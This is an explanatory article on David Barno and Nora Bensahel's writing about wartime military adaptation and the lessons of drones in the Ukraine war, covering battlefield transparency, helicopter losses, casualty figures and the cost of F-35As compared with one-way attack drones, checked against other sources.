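# David Barno and Nora Bensahel on drones, autonomy and the lessons of the war in Ukraine

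## Who are Barno and Bensahel, and how do they think armies change in war?

David Barno and Nora Bensahel are American defence writers who study how armed forces prepare for war and how they change during it. Barno is a retired lieutenant general of the US Army and Bensahel is a political scientist. Since 2015 they have written a joint column, Strategic Outpost, for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they used the column to argue that cheap drones and constant surveillance undercut basic assumptions of the US Army and Air Force. Much of the thinking behind those columns comes from their earlier work on Iraq and Afghanistan.

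Barno graduated from the military academy at West Point in 1976, led a company of Rangers (light infantry trained for raids) in the invasion of Grenada in 1983 and parachuted into Panama in 1989. His War on the Rocks author page, *David Barno*, lists him as the senior American commander of US and coalition forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005. The US military then had no official counterinsurgency doctrine more recent than the Vietnam War, so he based his campaign plan partly on his West Point class notes on revolutionary warfare and on books by T. E. Lawrence and others. He retired in 2006.

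Bensahel took her doctorate at Stanford and spent more than eleven years at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The Reserve Forces Policy Board's *Dr. Nora J. Bensahel* lists *After Saddam*, about the planning before the Iraq war and the occupation that followed, among her RAND reports. She and Barno ran a defence policy programme together at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then moved to American University. They are now Professors of Practice at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

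### The argument of *Adaptation under Fire*

Barno and Bensahel set out their views most fully in *Adaptation under Fire* (Oxford University Press, 2020), which grew out of a class they taught on the subject. They start from the poor record of military forecasting. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, said of American predictions about the next war since Vietnam: "We have never once gotten it right." Armed forces still have to buy weapons, write doctrine and train leaders years ahead, based on some prediction of the next war. Barno and Bensahel argue that because this prediction will be wrong, a force needs above all the ability to adapt once the fighting starts.

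Barno and Bensahel call the difference between the predicted war and the actual one the "adaptation gap". In *Falling into the Adaptation Gap* (Barno and Bensahel 2020), their summary of the book, they give several reasons why it is growing. Rivalry between great powers has returned alongside threats from smaller states and armed groups. Future wars will reach into space and computer networks, where planners have no history to guide them. Technology is also changing so quickly that planners can hardly guess which weapons they will face. They add that the gap is wider for the United States than for its likely enemies, because China or Russia can prepare for one main opponent in one region, while American planners must prepare for every likely enemy. An aggressor also chooses when the war starts and can open with a surprise attack.

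Barno and Bensahel quote the British historian Michael Howard, who thought wrong doctrine mattered less than the "capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives". Bryon Greenwald (2021), reviewing their book *Adaptation Under Fire* for *Joint Force Quarterly* under the same title, recalls a milder version of Howard's advice, that an army should at least avoid being "too badly wrong". The milder version, which gives a force more reason to care about its forecast, seems safer because aircraft and warships take many years to design and build, and a force that has bought the wrong ones cannot fix the problem in a month with better ideas.

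In their book, Barno and Bensahel define adaptation as "change in ways that keep pace with environmental demands", as quoted in Wavell Room's *#WavellReviews ‘Adaptation under Fire’* (2021). They distinguish it from innovation. Rebecca Marlow's review for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Adaptation Under Fire*, explains that innovators have plenty of time but few resources, while a force that adapts has resources but no time. Innovation usually happens in peacetime and adaptation in war.

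They then examine doctrine, technology and leadership, each of which can speed change or stop it.

Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how to fight. Barno and Bensahel compare the German and French armies at the start of the Second World War, and the Israeli and Egyptian armies in the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Marlow reports that they are interested in how much room each doctrine left for initiative, rather than how accurate it was on the first day. The 1973 war shows why a doctrine can be accurate at first without leaving enough room for initiative. Egypt's army followed a carefully rehearsed plan to cross the Suez Canal and surprised the Israelis, but within two weeks Israeli troops had recovered and crossed the canal in the other direction. In Iraq, the US Army was slow to rewrite its doctrine. Its new counterinsurgency manual appeared in 2006, more than three years into the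 war, and Greenwald notes that General David Petraeus published it in record time by bypassing the Army's bureaucracy.

Barno and Bensahel judge technological adaptability by whether a force can modify the equipment it has and quickly buy what it lacks. One of the book's historical examples is the American Sherman tank of the Second World War, which Marlow describes as a failure of the institution, not the crews.

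Barno and Bensahel write that leadership "may be the most important factor affecting wartime adaptability", a line James M. Kennedy quotes in his review of *Adaptation under Fire* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. They think good leaders can make up for poor doctrine or equipment, but neither can make up for poor leaders. Their good examples are mostly junior leaders, such as Captain John Abizaid, who changed his company's plan in the middle of the Grenada invasion. Their bad examples include two four-star generals, George Casey in Iraq and David McKiernan in Afghanistan, whom they fault for holding on to strategies that did not fit the wars they were fighting. Kennedy finds this criticism especially convincing because Barno had himself held the top command in Afghanistan. A reader could also find it less convincing for that reason, since Barno is judging a man who later led the same war.

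### Roadside bombs in Iraq

Barno and Bensahel's most pointed example shows the same pattern of quick change at the front and slow change at the top. After the 2003 invasion, Iraqi insurgents began hiding improvised explosive devices (homemade bombs) in or beside roads. Many American troops were driving Humvees, light utility trucks with little or no armour.

The soldiers and marines reacted first, using their maintenance shops to make improvised armour, and the best designs spread quickly from unit to unit. Barno and Bensahel count this as adaptation at its best, but steel plate on the doors did little against blasts from underneath, and the bombings continued. The troops needed a vehicle that sat high off the road, with a V-shaped hull to push the blast outwards. South African forces had used such vehicles decades earlier. The American version was the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle,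 or MRAP.

No workshop in Iraq could build an MRAP, so the decision passed to the Army and the Marine Corps, and both resisted buying the vehicle in quantity for several years. Large numbers reached the troops only after Gates personally intervened. The case fits a tension in the American system that Barno and Bensahel describe elsewhere in the same summary, between commanders in the field, who worry about the current fight, and the services, which hold the money and are preparing for future ones. They describe a similar case with Palantir's intelligence software, which marines and special operations troops used successfully in Afghanistan. The Army repeatedly refused to buy it because it threatened the Army's own, less effective programme.

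These cases are persuasive, but Barno and Bensahel picked them knowing how they ended. Field units request many things in a war, and some of those requests are bad. To judge whether the services were too slow in general, a reader would also need to see the requests they were right to refuse.

Barno and Bensahel therefore want adaptability added to the official principles of war, and exercises in which the opposing side can do as it likes. They want units to train with networks and satellite links cut, and equipment that works without them. They also want officers' performance reports to grade how well the officers adapt.

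Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book, disagreeing only on smaller points. Greenwald, who has long taught at a military staff college, thinks Barno and Bensahel are unfair to such colleges. Marlow finds the historical chapter on technology less cohesive than the chapters around it. Kennedy says the book's biggest flaw is its focus on the Army and land wars, since the history of air and naval warfare also offers good examples. The last two criticisms are more relevant to the pair's later work, because within four years they told the US Air Force that a new technology had overturned its main mission.

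They also discussed the book in *Adapting During War* (2022), a podcast interview by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The host, John Amble, asked them about the characteristics of an adaptable force, the leaders who create one, and whether doctrine helps or hinders adaptation. The institute reissued the episode on 30 June 2022 as a framework for understanding adaptation in Ukraine. But it had recorded the interview in early 2021, about a year before the invasion, so Barno and Bensahel were not commenting on the war.

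### What they expected in 2018

Barno and Bensahel distrust prediction, but they had made some fairly specific predictions themselves. In *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), they asked what a war between great powers would look like under the conditions named in the title. They took the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who uses it for the merging of digital, physical and biological technology since about 2000.

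Part of their answer was the return of mass, or sheer numbers. They drew on the defence analyst T. X. Hammes, who argued that the US military had spent decades trading numbers for precision, so that small forces with guided weapons could beat larger ones. Cheap manufacturing, particularly 3D printing, would let many more states and groups acquire large numbers of weapons. Barno and Bensahel concluded that the United States had to move away from a few extremely expensive systems towards smaller and cheaper ones, "especially masses of autonomous drones with swarming destructive power".

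They also took from Hammes the idea that such swarms "may make defense the dominant form of warfare", because a swarm makes it much easier to deny an enemy the use of a stretch of air, land or sea than to use it oneself. This favors the defender, who only has to make the space deadly to an attacker who must move through it.

Barno and Bensahel argued that the US military was "heavily over-invested in legacy systems" from the late twentieth century. Those systems had industrial and political backers, while new weapons took decades to arrive. China could buy the newest technology without paying to maintain so much old equipment. They also mentioned in the column that speed might force humans out of some decisions.

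### Kinds of drone, and how much they do for themselves

A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard. Barno and Bensahel write mainly about aerial drones, while Tsiporah Fried's Hudson Institute memo, *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (2025), covers aerial, land and sea drones in Ukraine.

The simplest drones are used for surveillance, and many are small quadcopters that anyone can buy, such as the Chinese DJI Mavic. They find targets and show gunners where their shells are landing, and some drop small bombs and fly home. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is small and cheap, and its pilot uses the picture from its camera to steer it, often straight into a vehicle or a trench. A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears and then dives on it. All drones that carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they strike are one-way attack drones, though writers often use the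 term only for larger, long-range models such as Ukraine's FP-1. Small Wars Journal describes nightly launches of such drones against oil depots and airfields behind the Russian lines. The more expensive drones include large reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper, which fires missiles and returns to base.

Drones of the same type can have different degrees of autonomy. A person steers a remotely controlled drone for the whole flight, usually over a radio link. Electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam, deceive or locate the enemy's equipment, can cut that link, and the drone is then usually lost. In a partially autonomous drone, software takes over some tasks. It may fly the drone to a set of coordinates, or keep it on a target the operator has already picked, so that the drone can still hit the target if the link is jammed in the last few hundred metres. A fully autonomous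 weapon searches for, selects and attacks a target without an operator's involvement after launch.

A long-range drone that flies all night to a fixed address has no pilot, but it isn't fully autonomous, because a person chose the address. A hundred FPV drones with a hundred pilots are a mass rather than a swarm, because the drones in a swarm coordinate with one another. People often mistake both cases for full autonomy.

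By this measure, the 2018 forecast was about half right for the first years of the war in Ukraine. Cheap drones did arrive in large numbers. Ukraine produced 4 million military drones in 2025 and planned 7 million for 2026, according to Small Wars Journal. But human pilots steered most of the small ones, and many early models were consumer products or were assembled from commercial parts. The column also covered railguns, hypersonic missiles, cyberattack and secret weapons, and with so many predictions, at least one was likely to prove right.

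### The columns on Ukraine

Four of their columns bear directly on the war:

- **June 2022.** In *The Other Big Lessons That the U.S. Army Should Learn from Ukraine* they argued that the Army might no longer be able to hide its forces, keep its helicopters alive or avoid very heavy losses.
- **December 2023.** In *Learning from Real Wars* they drew on Gaza as well as Ukraine to warn that the US military was unready for fighting in big cities, for skies full of cheap drones, and for private companies that had in effect become combatants.
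- **March 2024.** In *Drones, the Air Littoral, and the Looming Irrelevance of the U.S. Air Force* they argued that drones had taken the air littoral, the airspace from the ground up to several thousand feet, away from crewed aircraft.
- **December 2024.** In *America is Not Prepared for a Protracted War* they called for plans to raise troops, protect supply lines, expand arms production and defend the United States itself during a long war.

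No later column by the two on the war in Ukraine has been found. In April 2026, the newest entry on Bensahel's author page, War on the Rocks' *Nora Bensahel*, was *Rough Seas Ahead*, a March 2025 piece about the Trump administration and the military profession. The page is incomplete, though, as it omits the columns of June 2022 and March 2024. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Nora Bensahel* lists a 2026 Keogh Chair under her name, so she may have spoken about the war since.

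## Can an army still hide, fly helicopters and survive heavy losses?

In late May 2022, three months into the full-scale war, US Army Secretary Christine Wormuth named five lessons the Army was drawing from it: the value of good leadership, the importance of logistics, the danger of signals from phones and other devices giving away a unit's position, the need for defences against drones, and the need for large stocks of munitions. According to Breaking Defense's *US Army secretary* (2022), Army leaders were also saying that the war had validated their modernisation plans, which included new helicopters.

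Barno and Bensahel replied in their column of 27 June that Wormuth's lessons were worthy but did not go far enough in questioning the Army's assumptions, and they added five of their own. They argued that the Army should put Europe ahead of Asia, because a war with China would be fought mainly by ships and aircraft, while Russia threatens NATO's members by land. It should also keep and expand its programmes for training foreign forces, which had done much to strengthen Ukraine's military since 2014. The other three lessons, on hiding, helicopters and heavy losses, were less comfortable.

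### Hiding on a transparent battlefield

Ukrainian soldiers and civilians used their phones to film Russian units and report where they were going. Commercial drones added video from above, and private companies sold cheap satellite images. Together these sources exposed Russian positions to a degree that Barno and Bensahel call unprecedented. The US Army would face the same problem, since it also depends on large formations of tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Darkness used to protect American troops more than it protected their enemies, but newer sensors can increasingly detect troops in the dark. Barno and Bensahel expected artificial intelligence to make detection even deadlier by tracking subtle patterns in how forces move.

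The same sensors can watch an army's supply bases and truck convoys. American units depend on goods that travel through overseas staging bases, often along unsecured commercial supply chains, and a fuel truck is much easier to destroy than a tank. An enemy might therefore find it easier and more effective to cut off supplies than to attack the fighting units.

People serving at the Army's combat training centres had told Barno and Bensahel that exercises rarely simulated these dangers realistically because doing so was too disruptive. If the opposing side destroys the fuel convoys on the first morning, for example, the tank crews get little other training that week. The claim rests on private conversations, and the Army has since made some changes. By September 2024 Wormuth was saying that drones had made concealment very difficult and forced the Army to disperse its troops and equipment,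 as RFE/RL's *U.S. Army Already Implementing Key Lessons From Ukraine War, Chief Says* reports.

Wormuth had accepted the basic point from the start, saying in May 2022 that the future battlefield "will be highly transparent". She took this mainly as a reason for the Army to give off fewer signals, while Barno and Bensahel thought it threatened the Army's doctrine, organisation and main vehicles.

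Later accounts from the front mostly support their description. Harding, in *Ukraine front line reduced to 'robotic kill zone'*, reports on a February 2026 talk at the London think tank Chatham House by General Valerii Zaluzhny, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024. Zaluzhny called the battlefield "completely transparent" and described a zone about 30 km deep in which drones dominate and few people can work. Drones there can destroy supply hubs, command posts and groups of soldiers far from the trenches. He said the zone was still growing and that the rear was no longer safe up to 50 km back.

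The warning about supply lines has also held up well. In *Innovation and Adaptation* (2026), Bolton and Nagl summarise a US Army War College study of the war's third year and find that Ukrainian drones pushed Russian artillery support and supply dumps ever farther from the front. They add that sensors and long-range weapons regularly threaten deliveries on both sides.

### Does transparency stop attacks?

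It is harder to say whether this surveillance makes attacks fail. Those who think it does argue that an attacker has to gather troops and vehicles at one point to break through a defended line, and that on a transparent battlefield the defender sees them gathering and hits them with artillery, missiles and drones before they can move. Many observers explained the failure of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive this way.

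CNAS's *How an Army of Drones Changed the Battlefield in Ukraine* (2023) calls that explanation the "new conventional wisdom" and says it needs qualifying. The Russians had layered defences, counterattacked fiercely and accepted heavy losses, while Ukraine's first attacks were uncoordinated and some Western weapons arrived late. Bolton and Nagl add that Ukraine used inexperienced brigades with too little mine-clearing equipment and air support. Minefields stopped armies long before quadcopters existed. Hackett and Nagl's *A Long, Hard Year* (2024) notes that techniques for clearing such obstacles have not evolved in half a century.

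Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer, and Jason LeVay, who teaches at the Army's staff college, take this further in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), which compares drones to medieval cavalry. They argue that knights dominated European battlefields because the states that had once trained disciplined infantry had collapsed, and that the knights lost when the Swiss trained such infantry again. Drones, they say, are similarly effective in Ukraine because Russia cannot manoeuvre or win control of the air. Drone crews need launch sites and control posts, and a fast-moving army with good air support could overrun or bomb them.

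The argument is good, but it may reverse cause and effect. Armies manoeuvre by combined arms, with infantry, tanks, artillery, engineers and aircraft working closely together. Hackett and Nagl found that the techniques that keep troops alive under constant observation also undermine combined arms. If so, constant observation caused some of the poor manoeuvre in Ukraine, and that poor manoeuvre can't be used to dismiss its importance. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that they called drones revolutionary in 2025 and changed their minds because they read more military history, not because the war had changed. They also allow that Western analysts may have judged Russia too much by Western ideas of good manoeuvre. No army of the kind they have in mind has yet fought an enemy with this many drones, so their prediction is untested.

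Ukraine's surprise attack into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is the best evidence against the strong version of the transparency claim. Barno and Bensahel had written that the ability to achieve surprise was "evaporating". Bolton and Nagl explain that the Ukrainians used cyber operations, electronic warfare and large numbers of drones to help deceive the Russians, then sent mechanised troops against weak points in the Russian deployment. Ukraine later lost most of the ground it took. Kursk suggests that an army can still surprise an enemy that has sensors everywhere, at least for the opening weeks and where the defences are thin. It doesn't show that an army can break through a deep, fully manned line like the one Ukraine met in 2023.

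### Helicopters

The US Army has relied heavily on helicopters since Vietnam, and in 2022 it had more than 3,500. They carry troops and supplies, scout, and fire on the enemy. Barno and Bensahel argued that helicopters could do all this mostly because America's recent enemies had few real air defences and could rarely attack helicopter bases. A stronger enemy could hit helicopters in the air, on landing zones and at their bases, using shoulder-fired missiles, drones, loitering munitions and long-range weapons. Newer models would be faster, but still slower than the A-10, a Cold War ground-attack jet that many consider obsolete because it is slow.

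As evidence, Barno and Bensahel noted that Russia had reportedly lost more than 170 helicopters in four months, while the United States had lost fewer than 75 in combat during two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The Russian figure is close to the Ukrainian General Staff's claim at the time, as reported in Balachuk's *Russia’s losses to date* (2022). The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of June 28, 2026* (2026) gives a later total from the same series. Armies tend to overstate the losses they inflict, so it helps to compare these claims with counts based on visual evidence. Oryx (2022), an open-source project, keeps a running list based mainly on photographs and video, and warns that the true number is probably much higher. Aviation Week's *Ukraine Inflicts Heavy Helicopter Losses On Russia* and The EurAsian Times give visually confirmed totals from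 early in the war.

| Date | Russian helicopters lost | Type of count |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2022 | about 30 | visually confirmed (Aviation Week) |
| 28 June 2022 | 185 | Ukrainian claim (Balachuk) |
| Late October 2022 | 54 | visually confirmed (The EurAsian Times) |
| 28 June 2026 | 353 | Ukrainian claim (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence) |
| Late November 2026 | 185, including 38 damaged | visually confirmed (Oryx) |

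When the column appeared, the confirmed total was probably between 30 and 54, less than a third of the column's figure. Oryx took nearly five years to reach the number Ukraine had claimed after four months.

Couch and Lindell (2010), in *Study on Rotorcraft Safety and Survivability*, counted 70 US helicopters lost to hostile fire between October 2001 and September 2009. The column's figure of under 75 for two decades would leave at most four more losses in the next twelve years, so it is probably a little low or uses a narrower definition. Accidents destroyed or badly damaged another 305 helicopters in the same eight years.

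The better numbers still show a contrast, though a smaller one. Russia's confirmed losses in the first eight months ran at nearly seven a month, about nine times the American rate from 2001 to 2009. A fair comparison would also account for how much each side flew. Couch and Lindell calculated that American forces had 2.31 combat losses per 100,000 flight hours in Iraq and Afghanistan, against 16.26 in Vietnam. No such figure is available for Russia.

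Vietnam is also a reason to be careful about what heavy losses prove. The United States lost 2,066 helicopters to enemy fire there and responded by building tougher ones. It required the design that became the Black Hawk to keep flying for at least 30 minutes after a hit from an armour-piercing rifle-calibre bullet. The comparison in the column shows that helicopters are lost much faster when the enemy has real air defences, which is important for an army that had not faced any for decades, but it can't show that helicopters are obsolete.

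Russia's attack helicopters recovered. Army Technology reports that Russian helicopter losses fell by 52 percent in the war's second year. It attributes just under half of the losses to shoulder-fired missiles, followed by small arms, anti-tank weapons and anti-aircraft guns, and does not list drones as a cause. The Russians fitted the Ka-52 attack helicopter with better sensors and a longer-range missile, and often fired from behind their own lines. Ukrinform's *Russia loses nearly 40 Ka-52 combat helicopters in ongoing war* reports that British intelligence called the Ka-52 one of the "single most influential" Russian weapons in the south during the 2023 counteroffensive, even though Russia had lost about 40 of them. A NATO specialist quoted in Jennings (2025), *Russia's attack helicopter forces transition from 'easy target' to 'worst nightmare'*, said the fleet had gone from an easy target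 to the Ukrainians' worst nightmare.

Barno and Bensahel wrote a book about this kind of wartime adaptation, but the column gave it too little weight. Still, the recovery bears on only part of their argument. A helicopter can fire a missile from over its own troops, but it has to cross the front to carry soldiers into the enemy's rear. Their warning about bases also came true. Strikes on airfields hit fifteen Ka-52s and nine Mi-8s on 17 October 2023, according to Oryx figures cited in Shulman's *Ukrainians Destroyed About Half of Russia's Powerful Ka-52 Helicopter Fleet*.

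Barno and Bensahel wanted the Army to spend its helicopter money on other things. Expendable drones and loitering munitions would take over much of the scouting and close support, with more help from Air Force and Navy jets. Supply drones or ground vehicles, some of them robotic, would deliver cargo. Troops would move forward in armoured vehicles or infiltrate on foot in small groups. This last proposal seems the weakest, because their own argument about transparency implies that the enemy will see a line of armoured vehicles, and soldiers on foot can't cover as much ground in a night as a helicopter can in an hour.

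### What the Army did with its helicopter programmes

In February 2024 the Army cancelled its planned scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft. The Army had already spent about $2 billion on it, according to Whitcomb (2024), in *US Army ends Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft program*. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, explained the decision in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Aviation Investment Rebalance* (2024), saying the war in Ukraine showed "aerial reconnaissance has fundamentally changed".

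The decision only partly supports the column, because the main reason for it was money. The officials involved told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that buying the scout and a new assault aircraft together would have used up nearly the whole Army aviation budget (*Future Vertical Lift*, March 2026). The evidence from Ukraine that drones could do part of the scout's job was a secondary reason. GAO puts spending on the scout at about $2.6 billion.

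Most of the savings went to crewed helicopters rather than drones. The Army moved about $7.3 billion in planned spending out of the scout and two related projects. It put roughly $4.5 billion of that into new Black Hawk and Chinook transport helicopters, about $1 billion into barracks and some $300 million into a reconnaissance drone. In June 2025 it ended the drone programme too, preferring to buy commercial drones. The Army has, however, moved closer to Barno and Bensahel's view on scouting. It plans to take Apache attack helicopters out of its air cavalry squadrons and leave deep reconnaissance to drones.

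The Army kept the assault aircraft, which carries troops and is by far the larger programme. The Army estimates that developing and buying the aircraft, now called the MV-75 Cheyenne II, will cost about $100 billion, according to GAO. The MV-75 is a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. It should fly faster and farther than a Black Hawk, which would shorten its time in danger, but it would still be exposed when landing troops.

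The Army has tried to speed up the MV-75. FlightGlobal reported that George said in January 2026 that the aircraft would be flying with troops by the end of the year. That almost certainly won't happen, because the manufacturer, Bell, announced only on 16 November that it had finished the first fuselage, which it still had to join to the wing, according to D'Urso (2026), in *Bell Completes First MV-75 Fuselage*. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Backfills $200 Million For MV-75 Program* reports that the Pentagon found another $200 million for the programme in October. But the Army's commitment may not be final, since its acting chief had told lawmakers that the Army was looking again at its "whole aviation transformation" plan, according to the August report in Defense Daily's *Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft* (2026).

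### Fighting on after heavy losses

Barno and Bensahel also argued that any future war against a strong enemy would kill soldiers and destroy equipment on a scale the Army had stopped preparing for. The Army had planned for such losses during the Cold War because it expected a massive Soviet invasion of Western Europe. It stopped doing so after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not require it.

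They had raised this in 2016, when they urged the Army to practise rebuilding shattered units and to help survivors keep fighting. They also wanted it to practise creating new units, revive the Individual Ready Reserve (former soldiers whom the government can recall) and write a plan for rapid expansion. In 2021 the Army published its first new doctrine on rebuilding units since 1992, but Barno and Bensahel had heard that major exercises included little or no practice at rebuilding them. Public sources don't show whether that has changed.

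Barno and Bensahel were right about the scale of losses. Ukraine's official estimate of Russian personnel losses was about 35,000 when the column appeared and about 1.4 million four years later. These are one side's claims about its enemy, and the helicopter counts show that such claims can go far beyond the evidence, but both armies have clearly suffered enormous losses. Zaluzhny said at Chatham House that factories can mass-produce weapons, but replacing trained people takes a long time.

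Wagner, a Russian private military company, sent wave after wave of prisoners to attack the city of Bakhmut and kept fighting despite terrible losses. Hackett and Nagl report casualty rates of 60 percent in the prisoner units. Wagner could go on because its commanders, scouts and heavy-weapons crews stayed out of the assaults, so each new group of prisoners joined an organisation that still worked. No decent army could copy this, but the US Army might learn from how much Wagner relied on keeping experienced people alive.

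The column left out a further difficulty, evacuating the wounded. An army recovers partly by treating injured soldiers and sending them back to their units. Bolton and Nagl write that the time needed to evacuate casualties in Ukraine has more than doubled, because drones and other sensors also watch the routes to the field hospitals.

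## Have cheap drones taken control of the air from air forces?

In December 2023, Barno and Bensahel wrote that drones were making traditional concepts of air superiority "incomplete, if not obsolete". Air Force planners already accepted that in a major war they would control the air only in some places and for short periods. Barno and Bensahel thought even that was too hopeful, because cheap drones would fill the sky over any future battlefield.

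Barno and Bensahel took their evidence from two wars. In Ukraine, ground-based air defences limited what crewed aircraft could do, while drones watched the enemy, found targets for artillery and carried bombs. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, which effectively had no air force, used cheap drones to attack targets in Israel, which has one of the best air forces in the world.

Three months later, in March 2024, Barno and Bensahel went further and wrote that masses of drones had "wrested command of the air away from manned aircraft" above the modern battlefield. They said the Air Force would find it "very difficult, if not impossible" to win air superiority in future wars.

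To command the air, a force has to fly there and stop the enemy from doing so. Over most of the Ukrainian front, both sides' drones fly every day and neither side can keep the other's out. There are local exceptions. In February 2026 Ukrainian drone crews gained the advantage in part of Dnipropetrovsk region, which let Ukrainian troops push the Russians back from the town of Pokrovske, according to Small Wars Journal's *How the United States is Learning from Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026).

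"Air denial" describes the war in Ukraine better than "command of the air" does. It means making the air too dangerous for the enemy to use freely, even if one does not control it oneself. Kelly Grieco, a defence scholar at the Stimson Center in Washington, and Maximilian Bremer, then an Air Force colonel, argue in *Contesting the Air Littoral* that this is what drones do best. They had introduced the phrase "air littoral", from the naval word for coastal waters, shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. They take the idea of air denial from the naval theorist Julian Corbett, who thought that in most wars at sea neither side has command.

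### How an air force can win above and lose below

American military doctrine defines air superiority as enough control to operate at a given time and place "without prohibitive interference from air and missile threats". The definition doesn't specify an altitude, but in practice air forces fought for control at medium and high altitudes, because the winner there could usually protect the troops below. Enemy aircraft that came down to attack those troops were large and expensive, and they needed pilots and airfields.

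Crews can launch small drones from a field near the front, without an airfield, and can launch another if one crashes. Fast jets flying high overhead are poorly suited to finding them, and shooting one down can cost far more than the drone did. Grieco and Bremer cite US Navy ships in the Red Sea, which fired $2.1 million missiles at Houthi drones costing as little as a few thousand dollars.

Jets also have to return to base to refuel. In the race for Tunis in November 1942, the Allies flew nearly twice as many sorties as the Germans, but from distant airfields, so their fighters could rarely stay over the battlefield for more than ten minutes. The German dive bombers waited at nearby bases until the fighters had left. A drone's battery runs out sooner than a jet's fuel, but its crew can keep sending up replacements and so watch the same ground all day.

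Even before small drones, air forces that controlled high altitudes never fully controlled the air near the ground. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander proclaimed air supremacy on the tenth day, yet anti-aircraft guns and short-range missiles caused 71 percent of the coalition's aircraft losses. In Mosul in 2016 and 2017, American jets flew unopposed at high altitude while Islamic State quadcopters carrying explosives killed or wounded dozens of Iraqi soldiers.

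### Tower 22 and the growth in numbers

On 28 January 2024 a one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. Barno and Bensahel wrote that the attack ended almost 70 years in which the Air Force had kept air superiority over every battlefield where American troops fought. Later reports indicated the base had only limited defences against drones. Barno and Bensahel argued the US military had no reliable protection against small drones anywhere, let alone against the numbers that Ukrainian troops faced daily.

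Barno and Bensahel thought the Air Force was arguably doing the least of any service about the threat from cheap drones. The Army, whose soldiers were directly at risk, had just ordered 600 Coyote drones, which destroy other drones, and cancelled its new scout helicopter.

To illustrate the scale, Barno and Bensahel cited President Volodymyr Zelensky's call for Ukraine to get a million new drones in 2024 and his hope for another million from NATO countries. Ukraine made 4 million in 2025, and in July 2026 Zelensky put production at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Ukraine had planned to make 7 million in 2026, so he may have meant production capacity rather than deliveries. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that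 the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, a rise of about 270 percent rather than the 370 in the headline.

Zelensky said in September that captured documents showed Russia also plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

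Drones now also cause most Russian casualties. By Zelensky's count, they killed or seriously wounded 33,988 Russian soldiers in March 2026, while artillery and all other weapons accounted for 1,363. Drones thus caused 96 percent of these losses, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia's losses in March* (2026). The Ukrainian defence ministry claims that drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and 25 October 2026, with at least 26,000 in every full month, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026).

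The true share is probably lower, because Ukraine confirms these casualties by video, and attack drones film their own strikes, unlike weapons such as mines. In *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, gives a more cautious figure of up to 70 percent of casualties on some parts of the front, which would still make drones the main cause of casualties there.

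### One F-35A or 16,000 drones

To show what the Air Force gives up by buying crewed jets, Barno and Bensahel borrowed a calculation from T. X. Hammes, the analyst whose ideas about mass they had used in 2018. Hammes estimated that buying and operating an F-35A stealth fighter over its lifetime costs at least $460 million. A Sunflower, a Chinese one-way attack drone, costs about $30,000. He concluded that one F-35A costs as much as 16,000 Sunflowers. Because only about half of F-35As were fully mission capable at any time, he doubled the figure to 32,000.

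The division actually gives about 15,300 drones, and doubling that gives about 30,700, so the error is only about 4 percent. A bigger problem is that Hammes compares the jet's whole-life cost with the drone's purchase price, which leaves out the cost of storing, maintaining and launching a Sunflower. He puts the F-35A's purchase price at about $130 million, which would buy roughly 4,300 drones. The doubling also assumes that every drone works.

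Many of the drones would also never arrive. Ukraine's defence ministry said it intercepted 89.9 percent of Russian missiles and drones in March 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Russia lost over 35,000 soldiers in March* (2026). If defenders stopped Sunflowers at the same rate, about 1,550 of the 15,300 would get through, so each drone that arrived would cost roughly $300,000. That is still cheap compared with the Tomahawk and JASSM, two American long-range missiles, though they carry much larger warheads. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts their price at around $3.5 million each.

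The interception rate also changes with the technology. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Ukraine's interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia then began launching jet-powered models in large numbers, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine could stop fell.

The ratio also doesn't account for what the two aircraft can do. A Sunflower's range is limited to one load of fuel. An F-35A can refuel in the air, carry far heavier weapons, fight other aircraft and fly again the next day. It also allows the use of cheaper weapons. CSIS found that once American aircraft had worn down Iran's air defences in 2026, US pilots could fly with few limits and switch to less expensive munitions.

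Hammes had asked only whether one jet or thousands of drones would cause more trouble for air defences. The drones probably would, since a defender has to deal with each one. In April 2024 the United States and its partners shot down about 300 Iranian drones and missiles heading for Israel, and Grieco and Bremer cite an estimate that the defence cost at least ten times as much as the attack. But Barno and Bensahel complained that American troops had no protection from drones, and 15,000 attack drones would have protected Tower 22 no better than an F-35A did. They needed to compare the jet's price with the prices of interceptors, guns and radars, which they didn't give.

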